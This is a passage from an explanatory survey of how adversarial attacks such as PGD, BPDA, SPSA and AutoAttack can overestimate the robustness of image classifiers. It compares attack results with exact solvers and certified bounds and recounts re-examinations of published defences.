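The last column can be calculated from the other three and excludes images that the network misclassifies without any perturbation. At a radius of 0.1, PGD overestimated robust accuracy by only 0.3 points, partly because few images were vulnerable. At 0.4, the overestimate was almost 10 points.

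The gap does not always grow with the radius. Salman and colleagues obtained exact error rates for four MNIST networks with 200 ReLUs, also trained for provable robustness at radii from 0.1 to 0.4. PGD missed 9% to 12% of the vulnerable images at every radius, so it overestimated robust accuracy by 1.1 to 2.6 percentage points.

Tjeng and colleagues also grouped the vulnerable images by their exact distance to the nearest error and counted how often PGD succeeded with a single random start. It nearly always succeeded when the error was very close to the image, but its success rate fell sharply as the distance approached the radius. For example, on a network trained for a radius of 0.3, PGD did worst on images whose nearest error was just under 0.3 away.

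They explain this by the size of the region from which gradient steps lead to an error. The linear example roughly shows how quickly errors become rare as the radius shrinks towards the minimum ℓ∞ distance, which is 0.0714 in that example. Errors fill 14% of the allowed box at a radius of 0.15, but only 0.6% of it, in one corner, at a radius of 0.08. Every gradient step in a linear classifier leads towards that corner, but some starting points in a network lead elsewhere, and usually fewer lead to a small target. More restarts should therefore recover some of the missed errors.

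Tjeng and colleagues point out that a developer could therefore train a network so that as many adversarial examples as possible are just inside the radius. The network would look robust under PGD without being robust.

Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, found a case where PGD missed an adversarial example despite restarts. They ran PGD on the 1,365th MNIST test image, an eight, for 200 steps from ten random starts within an ℓ∞ radius of 0.1. The network, which had been trained for provable robustness, still classified the worst image PGD found as an eight. An exact solver found a perturbation within the same radius that changed the classification to a two.

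To see why, they plotted the loss on a plane through the original image, PGD's best result and the solver's result. On this plane, they found errors only in a corner of the allowed region. They suggest that PGD's steps were too long to settle there, so each projection sent the search from one edge of the region to another. The gradients over much of the plane also pointed away from the corner and towards the maximum PGD had found, where the image was still classified correctly. Smaller steps might fix the first problem but not the second. The example does not contradict Mądry's conjecture, which covers only attacks that rely on gradients.

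A single illustrative image doesn't show how common such failures are, but the paper's full results limit how common they can be. For its best network at a radius of 0.1, PGD found an error rate of 2.11% and the solver gave an upper bound of 2.23%, so PGD missed errors on at most 12 of the 10,000 test images. At a radius of 0.4, the figures were 10.34% and 14.88%. Part of this larger gap may come from images on which the solver timed out, which Gowal and colleagues counted as errors.

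### Bracketing the distance in larger networks

When exact solving takes too long, an evaluator can still bound the distance from above with an attack and from below with a certified bound. Most methods for certified bounds replace the network with a simpler approximation that allows every output the network can produce, and possibly others. If the approximation allows no errors within a given radius, the network has none there either.

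The simplest version, interval bound propagation, tracks only the lowest and highest value of each unit. A tighter one confines each ReLU's input and output to a triangle, whose upper edge is the straight line between the unit's two extreme points. Take a margin of

$$m=0.2+\max(0,t)-\max(0,t), \qquad -1\le t\le 1.$$

The two ReLUs cancel, so the margin is always 0.2. Interval propagation lets each vary independently from 0 to 1 and gives a lower bound of 0.2 − 1 = −0.8. The triangle relaxation gives a bound of −0.3, because in the worst case, at t = 0, the first output can be as low as 0 and the second as high as 0.5. Neither method can certify this classifier, even though its prediction never changes. In a deep network, loose bounds in the early layers also loosen the bounds in all the later ones.

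Salman and colleagues proved that a large family of existing methods can do no better than the best relaxation of each layer taken separately, which for ReLUs is the triangle. They then solved that relaxation exactly, which took more than 22 years of processor time across their experiments. For ten images each from MNIST and CIFAR-10, they compared the resulting ℓ∞ bounds with distances found by binary search with PGD. On MNIST networks with ordinary or adversarial training, the PGD distance was typically 1.5 to 5 times the certified bound. The ratio was below 1.5 for MNIST networks trained for provable robustness, and between 1.5 and 2 for all the CIFAR-10 networks.

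The gap between an attack's upper bound and a certificate's lower bound does not show which one is loose, but exact results on small networks suggest that it is mostly the lower bound. Tjeng and colleagues compared several certified bounds with exact distances on small MNIST networks. Under ℓ∞, even the best bound was less than half the true distance, while Marro and Lombardi's attacks overestimated the true distance by only a few per cent. A PGD distance twice the certified bound is therefore weak evidence that PGD has failed.

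Later methods narrowed the bracket considerably. Chiu and Zhang (2023), in *Tight Certification of Adversarially Trained Neural Networks via Nonconvex Low-Rank Semidefinite Relaxations*, returned to the networks from Salman's study. One adversarially trained network had a robust accuracy of 77.4% under an ℓ2 version of PGD. These were the accuracies that different methods could certify:

| Method | Certified robust accuracy | Gap to PGD |
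|---|---|---|
| Linear relaxation of the ReLUs | 20.9% | 56.5 points |
| α,β-CROWN, with a time limit | 67.2% | 10.2 points |
| Chiu and Zhang's method | 76.2% | 1.2 points |

The second method, α,β-CROWN, combines linear bounds with the kind of branching that exact solvers use. It won the international verification competition VNN-COMP in 2021 and 2022. Chiu and Zhang instead use a semidefinite relaxation, which tracks products between units and so retains some of the dependence that the triangles lose. An ordinary semidefinite relaxation needs about a million matrix entries for an MNIST network with 200 ReLUs. Their version stores a much smaller matrix from which the large one can be reconstructed.

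With their certificate, PGD's overestimate for this network is at most 1.2 points. The linear relaxation alone would have given a limit of 56.5 points for the same network and attack. A wide gap between the attack's bound and the certificate's bound can therefore come entirely from a loose certificate.

Large networks were much harder to certify. In 2018, Gowal and colleagues trained one with 1.8 million hidden units on ImageNet pictures reduced to 64 × 64 pixels. At an ℓ∞ radius of 1/255, its robust accuracy was between 6.1% and 9.1%. That range is narrow, but the network was only 16% accurate on unperturbed images. Gowal and colleagues also tested an adversarially trained network that was 30% accurate under PGD, but they could not certify any useful bound for it.

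### Why CLEVER is not a proof

CLEVER, which Weng and colleagues introduced in 2018, estimates the minimum distance without running an attack. It starts from a valid bound:

$$d_p(x)\ \ge\ \min\!\Big(\frac{m(x)}{L},\ R\Big), \qquad L=\max_{\|\delta\|_p\le R}\|\nabla m(x+\delta)\|_q.$$

If the margin never falls faster than L per unit of distance, it cannot reach zero before a distance of m(x)/L. The bound stays valid if L is replaced with a larger number, and some certified methods work this way. CLEVER instead estimates L by measuring the gradient at random points in the ball and extrapolating from the largest values with a statistical model of extremes. If this estimate is below the true L, the estimated distance can be too large.

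In the network with one input and two ReLUs, the margin at x = 0.5 is 0.2 and the steepest slope within R = 0.2 is 4. The formula gives 0.05, which is below the true distance of 0.15. But the slope is 4 only above x = 0.6. If no sample landed there, the largest sampled slope would be at most 1 and the formula would give 0.2, which is above the true distance. Random sampling is unlikely to miss a quarter of an interval, but for an image with hundreds of pixels, the steep region can be a tiny part of the ball. The statistical model can only extrapolate from the slopes in the sample. CLEVER's estimate can therefore be too high or too low, so it cannot serve as a lower or upper bound on the true distance.

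## Controlled studies of why attacks fail

Exact solvers can show how many errors an attack missed on a small network, but not why it missed them, and they rarely finish on large networks. Researchers have therefore also studied how attacks search for errors. They look for the point where an attack goes wrong, fix the problem and measure how far the robust accuracy falls.

### When cross-entropy rounds to zero

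Very large logits make the gradient of cross-entropy round to exactly zero, which stops PGD. With somewhat smaller logits, rounding can change the gradient's direction without erasing it. Take the logits (50, 30, 10), with the true class first. The gradient of the loss is

$$(p_1-1)\nabla z_1+p_2\nabla z_2+p_3\nabla z_3, \qquad p_2\approx 1-p_1\approx 2\times10^{-9},$$

and the third term is negligible. Single-precision numbers just below 1 are about 6 × 10⁻⁸ apart, so the computer stores p₁ as exactly 1 and loses the first term. It keeps p₂, because the format can represent far smaller numbers near zero. The attack then follows ∇z₂ when it should follow ∇z₂ − ∇z₁.

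Suppose ∇z₁ = (3, −1) and ∇z₂ = (1, 1). The correct direction is (−2, 2), and a sign step of size α along it lowers the margin by 4α. The rounded gradient points along (1, 1). A sign step in that direction raises both logits by 2α, so the margin doesn't change, and the evaluator gets no warning of the error.

Lee and Chandrakasan (2020), in *Rethinking Empirical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness Using First-Order Attack Methods*, found such tiny losses on networks with no defence at all. On a small CIFAR-10 network, many of the images that survived an attack had a loss below 10⁻⁸. Large weights inflate the logits, so the problem is worse when training doesn't penalise them. Of their remedies for white-box attacks, aiming the loss at the second most likely class worked best. In the example, that loss is about 20 and its gradient is close to ∇z₁ − ∇z₂, so rounding no longer matters.

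### Obfuscated gradients

Gradient masking can arise by accident during training. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, use the term "obfuscated gradients" for the narrower case in which the design of a defence makes masking unavoidable. They describe three types, at least one of which they found in seven of nine defences:

- Shattered gradients are missing or wrong, because the defence contains an operation without a usable derivative or is numerically unstable.
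- Stochastic gradients change from one pass to the next, because the defence randomises the network or its input.
- Vanishing or exploding gradients occur when a defence feeds its output back in as input many times. This amounts to a very deep network, through which the gradient shrinks or grows until it is useless.

They developed backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA) for shattered gradients. The attack runs the real defence on the forward pass, but on the backward pass it replaces the layer that shatters the gradients with a smooth function. If the layer's output is close to its input, as with a denoiser, the replacement can be the identity function.

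Suppose a defence rounds both coordinates to the nearest tenth before passing them to the linear classifier with margin 3x₁ + 4x₂ − 3. Near (0.5, 0.5), small changes don't affect the rounded input, so the gradient is zero and PGD does not move. BPDA ignores the rounding on the backward pass and uses the gradient (3, 4). With ℓ∞ steps of 0.03, the first step reaches (0.47, 0.47), which rounds back to (0.5, 0.5). The second reaches (0.44, 0.44), which rounds to (0.4, 0.4), where the margin is −0.2. The defence makes the classifier less robust at this input, because errors now begin just beyond an ℓ∞ distance of 0.05 instead of 0.0714.

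BPDA has to keep the forward pass exact and use the smooth replacement only in the backward pass. When Athalye and colleagues used the replacement in both passes, the attack became many times weaker on one defence and useless on another. BPDA also tends to need more steps than an ordinary attack because its gradients are approximate.

Attacks on randomised defences can use expectation over transformation (EOT), which averages the gradient over several random draws at every step. Carlini and colleagues suggest first fixing the randomness to a single value. If the attack still fails, something other than the randomness is causing the failure.

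Some defences run a long optimisation that moves the input to a nearby point in some set, and differentiating through this optimisation can make gradients vanish or explode. An attack can avoid this by changing variables so that it searches only among points already in the set. The defence leaves these points unchanged, so the attack does not need to differentiate through the optimisation.

The same problems keep appearing in new kinds of model. *Securing LLMs in the Wild* (2026) describes them in networks that store numbers at low precision to run on small devices, because the derivative of a rounding function is zero almost everywhere. *Auto-ART* (2026), a literature review, reports them in defences that clean the input with a diffusion model, an image generator that removes noise in many small steps. Some evaluations of these defences computed incorrect gradients through the steps. *Sensitivity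 as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) proposes a partly discrete layer. To guard against these problems, its evaluation attacks the network through a smooth version of the layer and also runs the gradient-free Square Attack.

### The threshold in Mądry's MNIST network

The first layer of Mądry's MNIST network discards faint pixels, which misdirects both ℓ1 and ℓ2 attacks even though the network was not designed to hide its gradients. If the cut-off is 0.3, an attacker with an ℓ2 radius of 1.5 could raise nine black pixels to 0.5, which is above the cut-off. But an ℓ2 step changes each pixel in proportion to its gradient, and the gradient is zero at black pixels, so the step changes only the pen strokes.

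Random starts don't solve this. Noise of ℓ2 size 1.5, spread over 784 pixels, changes a typical pixel by about 0.05, and noise of size 4.5 changes it by only about 0.16. In its developers' PGD tests, the network had quite good accuracy at a radius of 4.5, but the Brendel and Bethge attack found adversarial examples at a median distance of 1.15. That attack starts from an image of another digit, in which many of the pixels that matter are already above the cut-off.

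Tramèr and Boneh trained an MNIST network against gradient-based ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ attacks together. The network resisted ℓ∞ attacks but only appeared to resist ℓ1 and ℓ2 attacks, and gradient-free attacks reduced its accuracy to 52%. Adversarial training can correct only the errors found by the attack used in training, so the network may mask its gradients instead of becoming robust.

### Steps, starting points and the returned image

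An attack can also fail when the gradient is correct. Consider a single pixel with value 0.5, a radius of 0.1 and the margin

$$m(x)=\min\big(0.8,\ 10\,|x-0.57|-0.1\big).$$

The classifier errs only between 0.56 and 0.58, and the margin is flat below 0.48. These are five runs of PGD with sign steps:

| Start | Step size | Steps | Path | Returned value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.01 | 5 | rises to 0.55 | 0.55, correct |
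| 0.50 | 0.05 | 20 | alternates between 0.55 and 0.60 | 0.60, correct |
| 0.50 | 0.025 | 20 | ends up alternating between 0.55 and 0.575 | 0.55, correct |
| 0.45 | 0.01 | 20 | does not move | 0.45, correct |
| 0.50 | 0.01 | 20 | rises to 0.57 | 0.57, wrong |

The search stops before it reaches the error when it takes five steps of 0.01, and it jumps over the error when it takes steps of 0.05. With steps of 0.025, it lands on an error nine times but returns its last point, which the classifier classifies correctly. Returning the best point visited would fix this.

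The run from 0.45 starts where the margin is flat. The margin is flat over two fifths of the allowed interval, so a single random start fails 40% of the time even with a good step size. Ten independent starts all fail about one time in 10,000.

### Rounding to 8-bit pixels

Image files usually store each pixel at one of 256 brightness levels, while most attacks treat pixels as continuous. Suppose the two pixels in the linear example have levels 127 and 128, so that the margin is 128/255. The smallest ℓ∞ perturbation lowers both by 128/7 ≈ 18.3 levels. An attack that goes 1% further lowers them by about 18.5 levels and causes an error. Saving the result as an 8-bit image rounds both changes to 18 levels, which lowers the margin by only 126/255, so the classifier is correct again. The nearest misclassified 8-bit image is 19 levels away in ℓ∞ distance.

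The effect can be much larger on real networks. In the first trial of FMN, ℓ∞ perturbations of size 0.0004 were enough to fool undefended ImageNet networks on about half the images. That is a tenth of an 8-bit brightness level, so saving the perturbed image in 8-bit format would round every pixel back to its original value.

Such a distance is a valid upper bound if pixels are continuous, but not if the input must be an 8-bit image. In that case it makes the classifier look less robust than it is, whereas the usual mistake is to overestimate robustness. An evaluator who cares about image files should round the image before checking the classifier's decision, as DDN does.

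### How much the corrections change

Lee and Chandrakasan measured how near-zero loss, units that switch on or off, and too few steps affect attacks. A ReLU passes the gradient back only while it is on, so if a perturbation switches many units, the gradient at the start of the step no longer describes the network at the end. On one CIFAR-10 network, a single sign step of 8/255 switched 7.7% of the ReLUs and changed 20.6% of the selections in the max-pooling layers, which keep only the largest value in each small window. To address this, they used BPDA with smooth replacements for ReLU and max-pooling.

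The table shows the accuracy of three ordinary networks at an ℓ∞ radius of 4/255, before and after corrections for near-zero loss and switching. SVHN contains photographs of house numbers.

| Network | Sign method | Corrected | PGD | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, small, with batch normalisation | 28.7% | 6.9% | 6.3% | 0.1% |
| SVHN, wide residual | 49.7% | 34.3% | 4.1% | 3.7% |
| TinyImageNet, VGG-11 | 11.3% | 7.4% | 7.9% | 4.2% |

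Uncorrected PGD had as many random starts as corrected PGD had attempts, so the corrected version's gain didn't come from extra tries. Near-zero loss was the main problem on the CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet networks, while switching was the main problem on the SVHN network. Switching affected PGD less than the sign method because PGD takes shorter steps.

One experiment tested the effect of the number of steps on a CIFAR-10 network trained with an unusually strong penalty on large weights. At an ℓ2 radius of 0.5, five steps of PGD left the network with 7.11% accuracy, compared with 0.12% for a network trained without the penalty. After 100 steps its accuracy was below 0.1%, so the penalty had only slowed the attack. Better starting points also made the five-step attack more effective. Starting in an estimate of the direction in which the gradient changes fastest lowered the accuracy to 4.82%,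 with the same five backward passes in total. A start based on BFGS, a method that approximates curvature from successive gradients, lowered it to 3.60%.

These errors can also reverse conclusions about network design or create false ones. In one test, a network 16 times wider than another seemed 10.14 points more robust under ℓ2 PGD, but correcting for near-zero loss and switching reduced the difference to 0.41 points. In another, removing weights from a large network seemed to lower its robust accuracy by more than 25 points, but the attack had overestimated the original network's robustness, and the corrected drop was less than one point.

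Networks trained for provable robustness allow a comparison with proven accuracies, which come from the solver of Tjeng and colleagues:

| Network and ℓ∞ radius | PGD | Corrected PGD | Proven accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.4 | 54.96% | 54.09% | 52.40% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 78.96% | 77.35% | 75.81% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 51.76% | 51.18% | 49.80% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 23.49% | 22.86% | 22.40% |

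The corrections lowered robust accuracy by 0.58 to 1.61 points, which closed between 30% and 58% of the gap. The proven accuracy is exact only for the first network. For the others it is a lower bound, so attack failures may not account for all of the remaining gap. PGD also had only 10 backward passes on CIFAR-10, and a longer run might have found some of the same errors without the corrections. On the first network, though, the corrected attack still missed errors on 1.69% of the images, so these three problems don't fully explain why the attack fails.

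### Indicators of attack failure

In 2022, Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues, in *Indicators of Attack Failure*, turned this kind of diagnosis into six automatic tests. Each one looks for a particular failure and has a matching remedy:

| Indicator | When it triggers | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Unavailable gradients | the gradient is zero, or computing it returns an error | BPDA |
| Unstable predictions | the loss differs by at least 10% on average at 100 random points within an ℓ2 distance of 0.001 | EOT |
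| Silent success | the last point is not an error but an earlier one was | return the best point |
| Incomplete optimisation | the last ten steps still contribute at least 1% of the total improvement in the loss | more steps or a larger step size |
| Transfer failure | the result fools the simplified model under attack but not the real defence | include the whole defence in the attack |
| Unconstrained failure | the attack fails even with no limit on the perturbation | a different loss |

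An evaluator runs the first two tests, for unavailable gradients and unstable predictions, before the main attack, since either problem would make the attack a waste of time. If the attack still fails and no other indicator explains why, the evaluator runs the unconstrained test last. These three tests need only a few images, and the experiments used ten.

They tried the indicators on seven published defences, using 100 test images each. For comparison, they ran Auto-PGD with cross-entropy and with the difference-of-logits ratio. The figures are robust accuracies:

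| Defence | Original attack | Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | Auto-PGD, ratio | Repaired attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defensive distillation | 95% | 99% | 0% | 1% |
| k-winners-take-all | 67% | 35% | 28% | 9% |
| Random input transformations | 32% | 12% | 12% | 0% |
| Diverse ensemble | 48% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Detector of adversarial examples | 77% | 3% | 68% | 1% |
| JPEG compression | 74% | 51% | 70% | 1% |
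| Deep neural rejection | 75% | 2% | 20% | 3% |

Defensive distillation trains a network to give extremely confident outputs, which makes the gradient of cross-entropy vanish. Computing the gradient from the logits instead fixed the attack. K-winners-take-all keeps only the largest outputs of each layer, so tiny changes to the input make the loss jump. The original attack on this defence had also discarded adversarial examples it had found for 23% of the images. The repaired attack averaged over 2,000 random neighbours, took more steps and returned the best point it found.

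The original evaluation of JPEG compression ran DeepFool on the network without the compression and relied on the adversarial examples transferring to the defended network. DeepFool stops just past the decision boundary, so its examples are misclassified with low confidence and rarely fool a different model. The repaired attack used BPDA to approximate gradients through the compression and optimized for high-confidence errors.

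Auto-PGD's automatic step sizes were enough to break the diverse ensemble, whose original evaluation had used only ten steps. But neither loss was reliable on its own, since cross-entropy failed on defensive distillation and the ratio loss failed on the detector. Running both losses and keeping the lower accuracy would still have given accuracies of 28% for k-winners-take-all, 12% for the random transformations and 51% for JPEG compression.

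Pintor and colleagues mostly chose defences whose original evaluations were already known to be wrong, so the experiment shows that the indicators can detect known failures, but not how often they would miss a new one. As controls, the researchers attacked an undefended network and an adversarially trained one, and no indicator triggered on either. On k-winners-take-all, two indicators still triggered after the repairs, so its true robust accuracy may be below 9%.

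They also tested six more recent robust classifiers with Auto-PGD. The unconstrained attack failed on all ten images for one classifier and on two to five of the ten for each of the others. They call all six evaluations unreliable, which seems too strong for the five with partial failures. Getting stuck far from the original image is a defect in the search, but it does not show that the search missed errors within 8/255.

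### Sanity checks and their limits

Most evaluators rely on simpler checks. Athalye and colleagues listed five warning signs of masked gradients, and Carlini and colleagues expanded them into a longer checklist. The usual checks are:

- Accuracy should fall to zero at a large enough radius. At an ℓ∞ radius of 0.5, an attacker can turn any image into the same uniform grey, so no classifier can do better than guessing.
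- A larger radius should never reduce the attack's success.
- An iterative attack should beat a single step, and extra steps should never help the defender. If doubling the number of steps still lowers robust accuracy, the attack needed more of them.
- Gradient-free attacks should not beat gradient attacks, either overall or on more than a few individual images.
- Random sampling, with 100,000 points or more per image, should not find errors that the gradient attack missed.

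A failed check usually indicates a faulty attack, since the evaluator already knows that a better result exists, and does not mean that the classifier is weak. For example, Square Attack slightly outperformed PGD with 50 restarts on Mądry's MNIST network, but the network is still highly robust under ℓ∞. Carlini and colleagues cite Mądry's work as a strong defence that doesn't meet every item on their list, and warn that completely ineffective defences could meet them all.

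A model may pass a check for gradient masking only because the comparison attack was weak. *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines* (2026) compares PGD with SPSA, which estimates the gradient from the loss at random nearby points. SPSA was weaker on every model except one with a Laplace kernel, and the paper concludes that the other models do not mask their gradients. But SPSA used only 16 or 32 samples per gradient estimate on images with hundreds of pixels, so it might have lost to PGD even if PGD was performing badly. Gradient-free attacks also handle randomised models poorly, so this check is of little use for such models.

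*MPD-SGR* (Jiang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) reports that its defence for spiking networks shows none of the five warning signs. The units in these networks output either 0 or 1, so both training and attacks need an artificial "surrogate" gradient. The defence trains the network so that fewer units fall in the range where the surrogate is nonzero, which could weaken an attack that uses it. The paper tested two ways of computing the gradient, and both passed all five checks. Yet on one adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, PGD left 22.8% accuracy with one method and 58.7% with the other. An evaluator who had only the weaker method could have seen it pass every check and still overestimated robust accuracy by at least 35.9 points.

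A check can also be impossible to fail. In *When Normalization Selects the Sign*, Friedewald, Alla and colleagues (2026) ran masking checks on a simulated quantum classifier that detects false data in a power grid. All 50 test cases passed. One requirement was that the loss not decrease as the radius grows, but they guaranteed this by carrying the best attack from each smaller radius over to the larger ones. In the separate PGD runs, the full model's loss did decrease at some point in one run out of ten. They acknowledge that passing the checks is not evidence of worst-case robustness.

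### Smooth loss curves and aligned gradients

A loss that rises smoothly and gradients that keep pointing the same way suggest that PGD is working properly. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* tested whether they also indicate how robust a network is. The study trained the same small network on Fashion-MNIST, which contains greyscale images of clothing, with ℓ∞ perturbations of up to 0.1 or 0.2. It then recorded every step of PGD at a radius of 0.1 on 3,000 correctly classified images per network.

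| | Trained at 0.1 | Trained at 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity of successive gradients at the first step (1 = same direction) | 0.758 | 0.198 |
| Robust accuracy at radius 0.1 | 72.98% | 75.26% |
| Robust accuracy at radius 0.2 | 8.35% | 68.24% |

The loss curves of the two networks had almost the same shape, with average final losses of 0.388 and 0.440. Their gradients differed, but the network with the steadier gradients was far less robust at radius 0.2. An evaluator who treated smooth loss curves and aligned gradients as signs of robustness would have picked the wrong network.

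The comparison of losses is less striking than it looks, because the study recorded the curves at radius 0.1, where the networks are about equally robust and similar curves are expected. The 60-point difference between the networks is at radius 0.2. The results show that a PGD path at one radius can be a poor guide to robustness at another, though only for one data set and one small architecture.

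The study recommends counting the steps until the first error, which it found to separate the networks more clearly. At radius 0.1, however, the robust accuracies imply that about 85% of the correctly classified images survive on one network and 89% on the other, so the networks differ little. The share of images that survive all 20 steps is the robust accuracy of that run, so the step counts add information only about the images that fail.

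## Re-examinations of published defences

Developers of a new defence usually publish its robust accuracy at some radius. In a re-examination, other researchers test the defence at the same radius with a stronger attack. If they measure a lower accuracy, it replaces the published figure, and the first evaluation overestimated robustness by at least the difference.

### The ICLR 2018 defences

For their study of obfuscated gradients, Athalye and colleagues examined all nine defences at ICLR 2018, a major machine-learning conference, whose developers claimed white-box robustness without a proof. The new attacks defeated six of the seven defences with obfuscated gradients completely and the other one partly. Three of the cases, all at an ℓ∞ radius of 0.031, were:

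| Defence | Published accuracy | Stronger attack | New accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training, CIFAR-10 | 80% | BPDA through the encoding | 30% |
| Random resizing and padding, ImageNet | 32.8% | EOT over the random patterns | 0% |
| PixelDefend, CIFAR-10 | 46% | BPDA through the image clean-up | 9% |

A thermometer encoding replaces each pixel value with a row of bits that record which thresholds the value exceeds. With ten levels, a pixel of 0.66 becomes 1111110000. The bits jump from 0 to 1, so they have no useful gradient. The developers designed a special attack for this encoding and used it in training and testing. Athalye and colleagues instead used the real encoding on the forward pass and a smooth ramp on the backward pass.

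The resulting accuracy of 30% is well below the 47% that Mądry's adversarial training achieves without any encoding. The encoding made the network less robust because the network had learned to resist only a weak attack. The developers' own results were a warning sign, because adversarial examples made for a different network reduced accuracy to 67%, while a direct attack, which should have done more damage, reduced it only to 80%.

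The resizing defence was originally tested with attacks on a small, fixed set of resizing patterns, and an attack on all the patterns was dismissed as computationally impossible. Averaging the gradient over random patterns reduced accuracy to zero, even when an attack counted as successful only if it fooled the network ten times out of ten.

Two defences held up, Mądry's adversarial training and a variant of it. The variant's developers had claimed only 16% accuracy at about half the radius.

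### Attacks that need no gradient

Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, reached similar conclusions at almost the same time, partly by a different route. Where a defence had no usable gradient, they estimated one with SPSA. This method picks a random vector v whose entries are all +1 or −1 and compares the margin at two points a distance c either side of the input:

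$$\hat g=\frac{m(x+cv)-m(x-cv)}{2c}\,v.$$

The attack averages this estimate over many random vectors at each step. For example, if a defence rounds each coordinate to the nearest tenth before applying the linear classifier, the ordinary gradient is zero. At (0.5, 0.5) with c = 0.06, the margins for the vector (1, 1) are 1.2 and −0.2, so the estimate is (11.7, 11.7). For (1, −1), the margins are 0.4 and 0.6, and the estimate is (−1.7, 1.7). The average of the two estimates, (5, 6.7), points in the same direction as the classifier's gradient without rounding, (3, 4). On an image with thousands of coordinates, a good estimate needs far more than two vectors, so the method uses many queries.

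SPSA reduced the accuracy of PixelDefend on CIFAR-10 from 75% to 10%. The starting figure differs from the 46% in the table because Uesato and colleagues measured it themselves, using adversarial examples made for the undefended network. The final figure of 10% is close to the 9% reached with BPDA, even though BPDA approximates gradients and SPSA does not use them.

The high-level guided denoiser, a network that cleans an image before passing it to a classifier, won a 2017 competition against more than 100 attacks that had no access to the model. On ImageNet at a radius of 2/255, it kept 75% accuracy against adversarial examples made for the classifier alone. Both the denoiser and the classifier have ordinary gradients, so Uesato and colleagues needed only standard PGD, run on the two together, to reduce accuracy to 0%.

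### Thirteen defences with adaptive evaluations

These results led more developers to test their defences with adaptive attacks. The share of new defences tested this way rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini, Brendel and Mądry examined thirteen defences from leading conferences to see whether this testing had solved the problem. They circumvented all thirteen, although most of the developers had tried adaptive attacks.

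One defence combined several networks whose outputs form an error-correcting code, so that a few wrong outputs should not change the decision. Its reported accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 57% at an ℓ∞ radius of 0.031 and almost 40% at a radius of 0.5. At the larger radius an attacker can turn every image the same grey, so the attack used in the original evaluation must have been failing. It failed because a chain of exponentials and logarithms at the end of the model made the gradients numerically unstable. Removing these operations and attacking the logit margin brought accuracy below 20%. Targeting each wrong class, repeating the attack five times and keeping any error found during the attack brought it below 5%.

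The diverse ensemble, which Pintor's indicators later flagged as well, shows how much each repair can contribute. It had a published accuracy of 48.4% at a radius of 0.01 under attacks of ten steps. Tramèr and colleagues strengthened the attack in stages:

| Change to the attack | Remaining accuracy |
|---|---|
| Steps three times as long | 26% |
| 50 steps | 20% |
| 250 steps | 10% |
| Three runs per image | 7% |
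| Brendel and Bethge attack on the surviving images | 5% |
| Repeating that attack | 0% |

More than half of the overestimate of robustness came from the step size and the number of steps, and anyone could have found this by changing them. The developers had reported results for several attacks, but three of them were closely related to PGD, and all three failed.

One adversarially trained network that used the k-winners-take-all defence had a published accuracy of 50.0% at a radius of 8/255. An attack that averaged the gradient over 20,000 random nearby points at each of 100 steps reduced this to 0.16%.

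Tramèr and colleagues needed no new techniques to break the thirteen defences. Their main criticism is that developers often reused an adaptive attack that had broken an earlier defence without redesigning it for their own. Because no single strategy would have worked on all thirteen, they concluded that adaptive attacks cannot be automated.

### AutoAttack

In the same year, Croce and Hein automated as much of the evaluation as they could. Detailed guidelines for evaluators had existed since 2019, when Carlini and colleagues observed that most proposed defences soon turn out not to work. Croce and Hein found that even developers who tried to follow the guidelines could end up with a poor evaluation. Their remedy, AutoAttack, leaves the evaluator nothing to tune. It runs four attacks in a fixed order, each only on the images that survived the previous ones:

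- Auto-PGD on cross-entropy, with one run of 100 steps.
- Auto-PGD on a targeted version of the difference-of-logits ratio, with 100 steps for each of the nine wrong classes that score highest on the original image.
- FAB, also targeted at those nine classes with 100 steps each.
- Square Attack, with one run of 5,000 queries.

Square Attack uses only the network's output scores. It changes the colour of a randomly placed square of pixels within the allowed radius, keeps the change if the loss improves, and tries another square. If all four attacks fail on an image, they have used 1,900 gradient steps and 5,000 Square Attack queries on it.

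The four attacks tend to fail for different reasons. Large logits can stop Auto-PGD on cross-entropy, but not Auto-PGD on the targeted ratio or FAB. FAB looks for the nearest error rather than any error within the radius. Masked gradients can mislead all three, but they don't affect Square Attack. The settings are the same for every network, data set and norm, so a developer cannot weaken the test by choosing poor settings.

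These are the robust accuracies for five of the networks, in per cent:

| Network | Cross-entropy | Ratio | FAB | Square Attack | All four | Published |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry, CIFAR-10 | 44.75 | 44.28 | 44.75 | 53.10 | 44.04 | 47.04 |
| Mądry, MNIST | 90.57 | 90.57 | 93.69 | 88.56 | 88.50 | 89.62 |
| TRADES, CIFAR-10 | 55.28 | 53.10 | 53.45 | 59.43 | 53.08 | 56.43 |
| k-winners-take-all, CIFAR-10 | 39.99 | 32.34 | 79.28 | 20.44 | 18.50 | 52.4 |
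| Highest published CIFAR-10 figure | 71.40 | 37.54 | 38.99 | 66.88 | 36.45 | 68.7 |

TRADES is a form of adversarial training with separate terms for ordinary accuracy and robustness. On the TRADES network and Mądry's CIFAR-10 network, Square Attack was by far the weakest of the four attacks, but it was the strongest on k-winners-take-all, where FAB found no adversarial examples. No single attack was reliable on its own. In the worst cases, the cross-entropy attack left accuracy 89 percentage points higher than the strongest attack did, Square Attack left it 70 points higher, and FAB 59. The targeted ratio attack never left it more than 12 points higher.

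The full evaluation covered 49 deterministic networks and a group of randomised ones. AutoAttack gave a lower accuracy than the published figure for 48 of the 49. For the other network, whose developers had run PGD for 200 steps from 180 starting points, the two figures differed by 0.03 points. Accuracy fell by more than 10 points for 13 networks and by more than 30 points for eight of them.

Accuracy fell by less than 7 points for at least 34 of the 49 networks, and the median reduction was about 4 points. *Auto-ART*, Talluri's 2026 literature review, describes overestimates above 10 points "in most cases", but only 13 were that large. Some of the smaller differences may come from sampling, because several developers had tested on only part of the test set.

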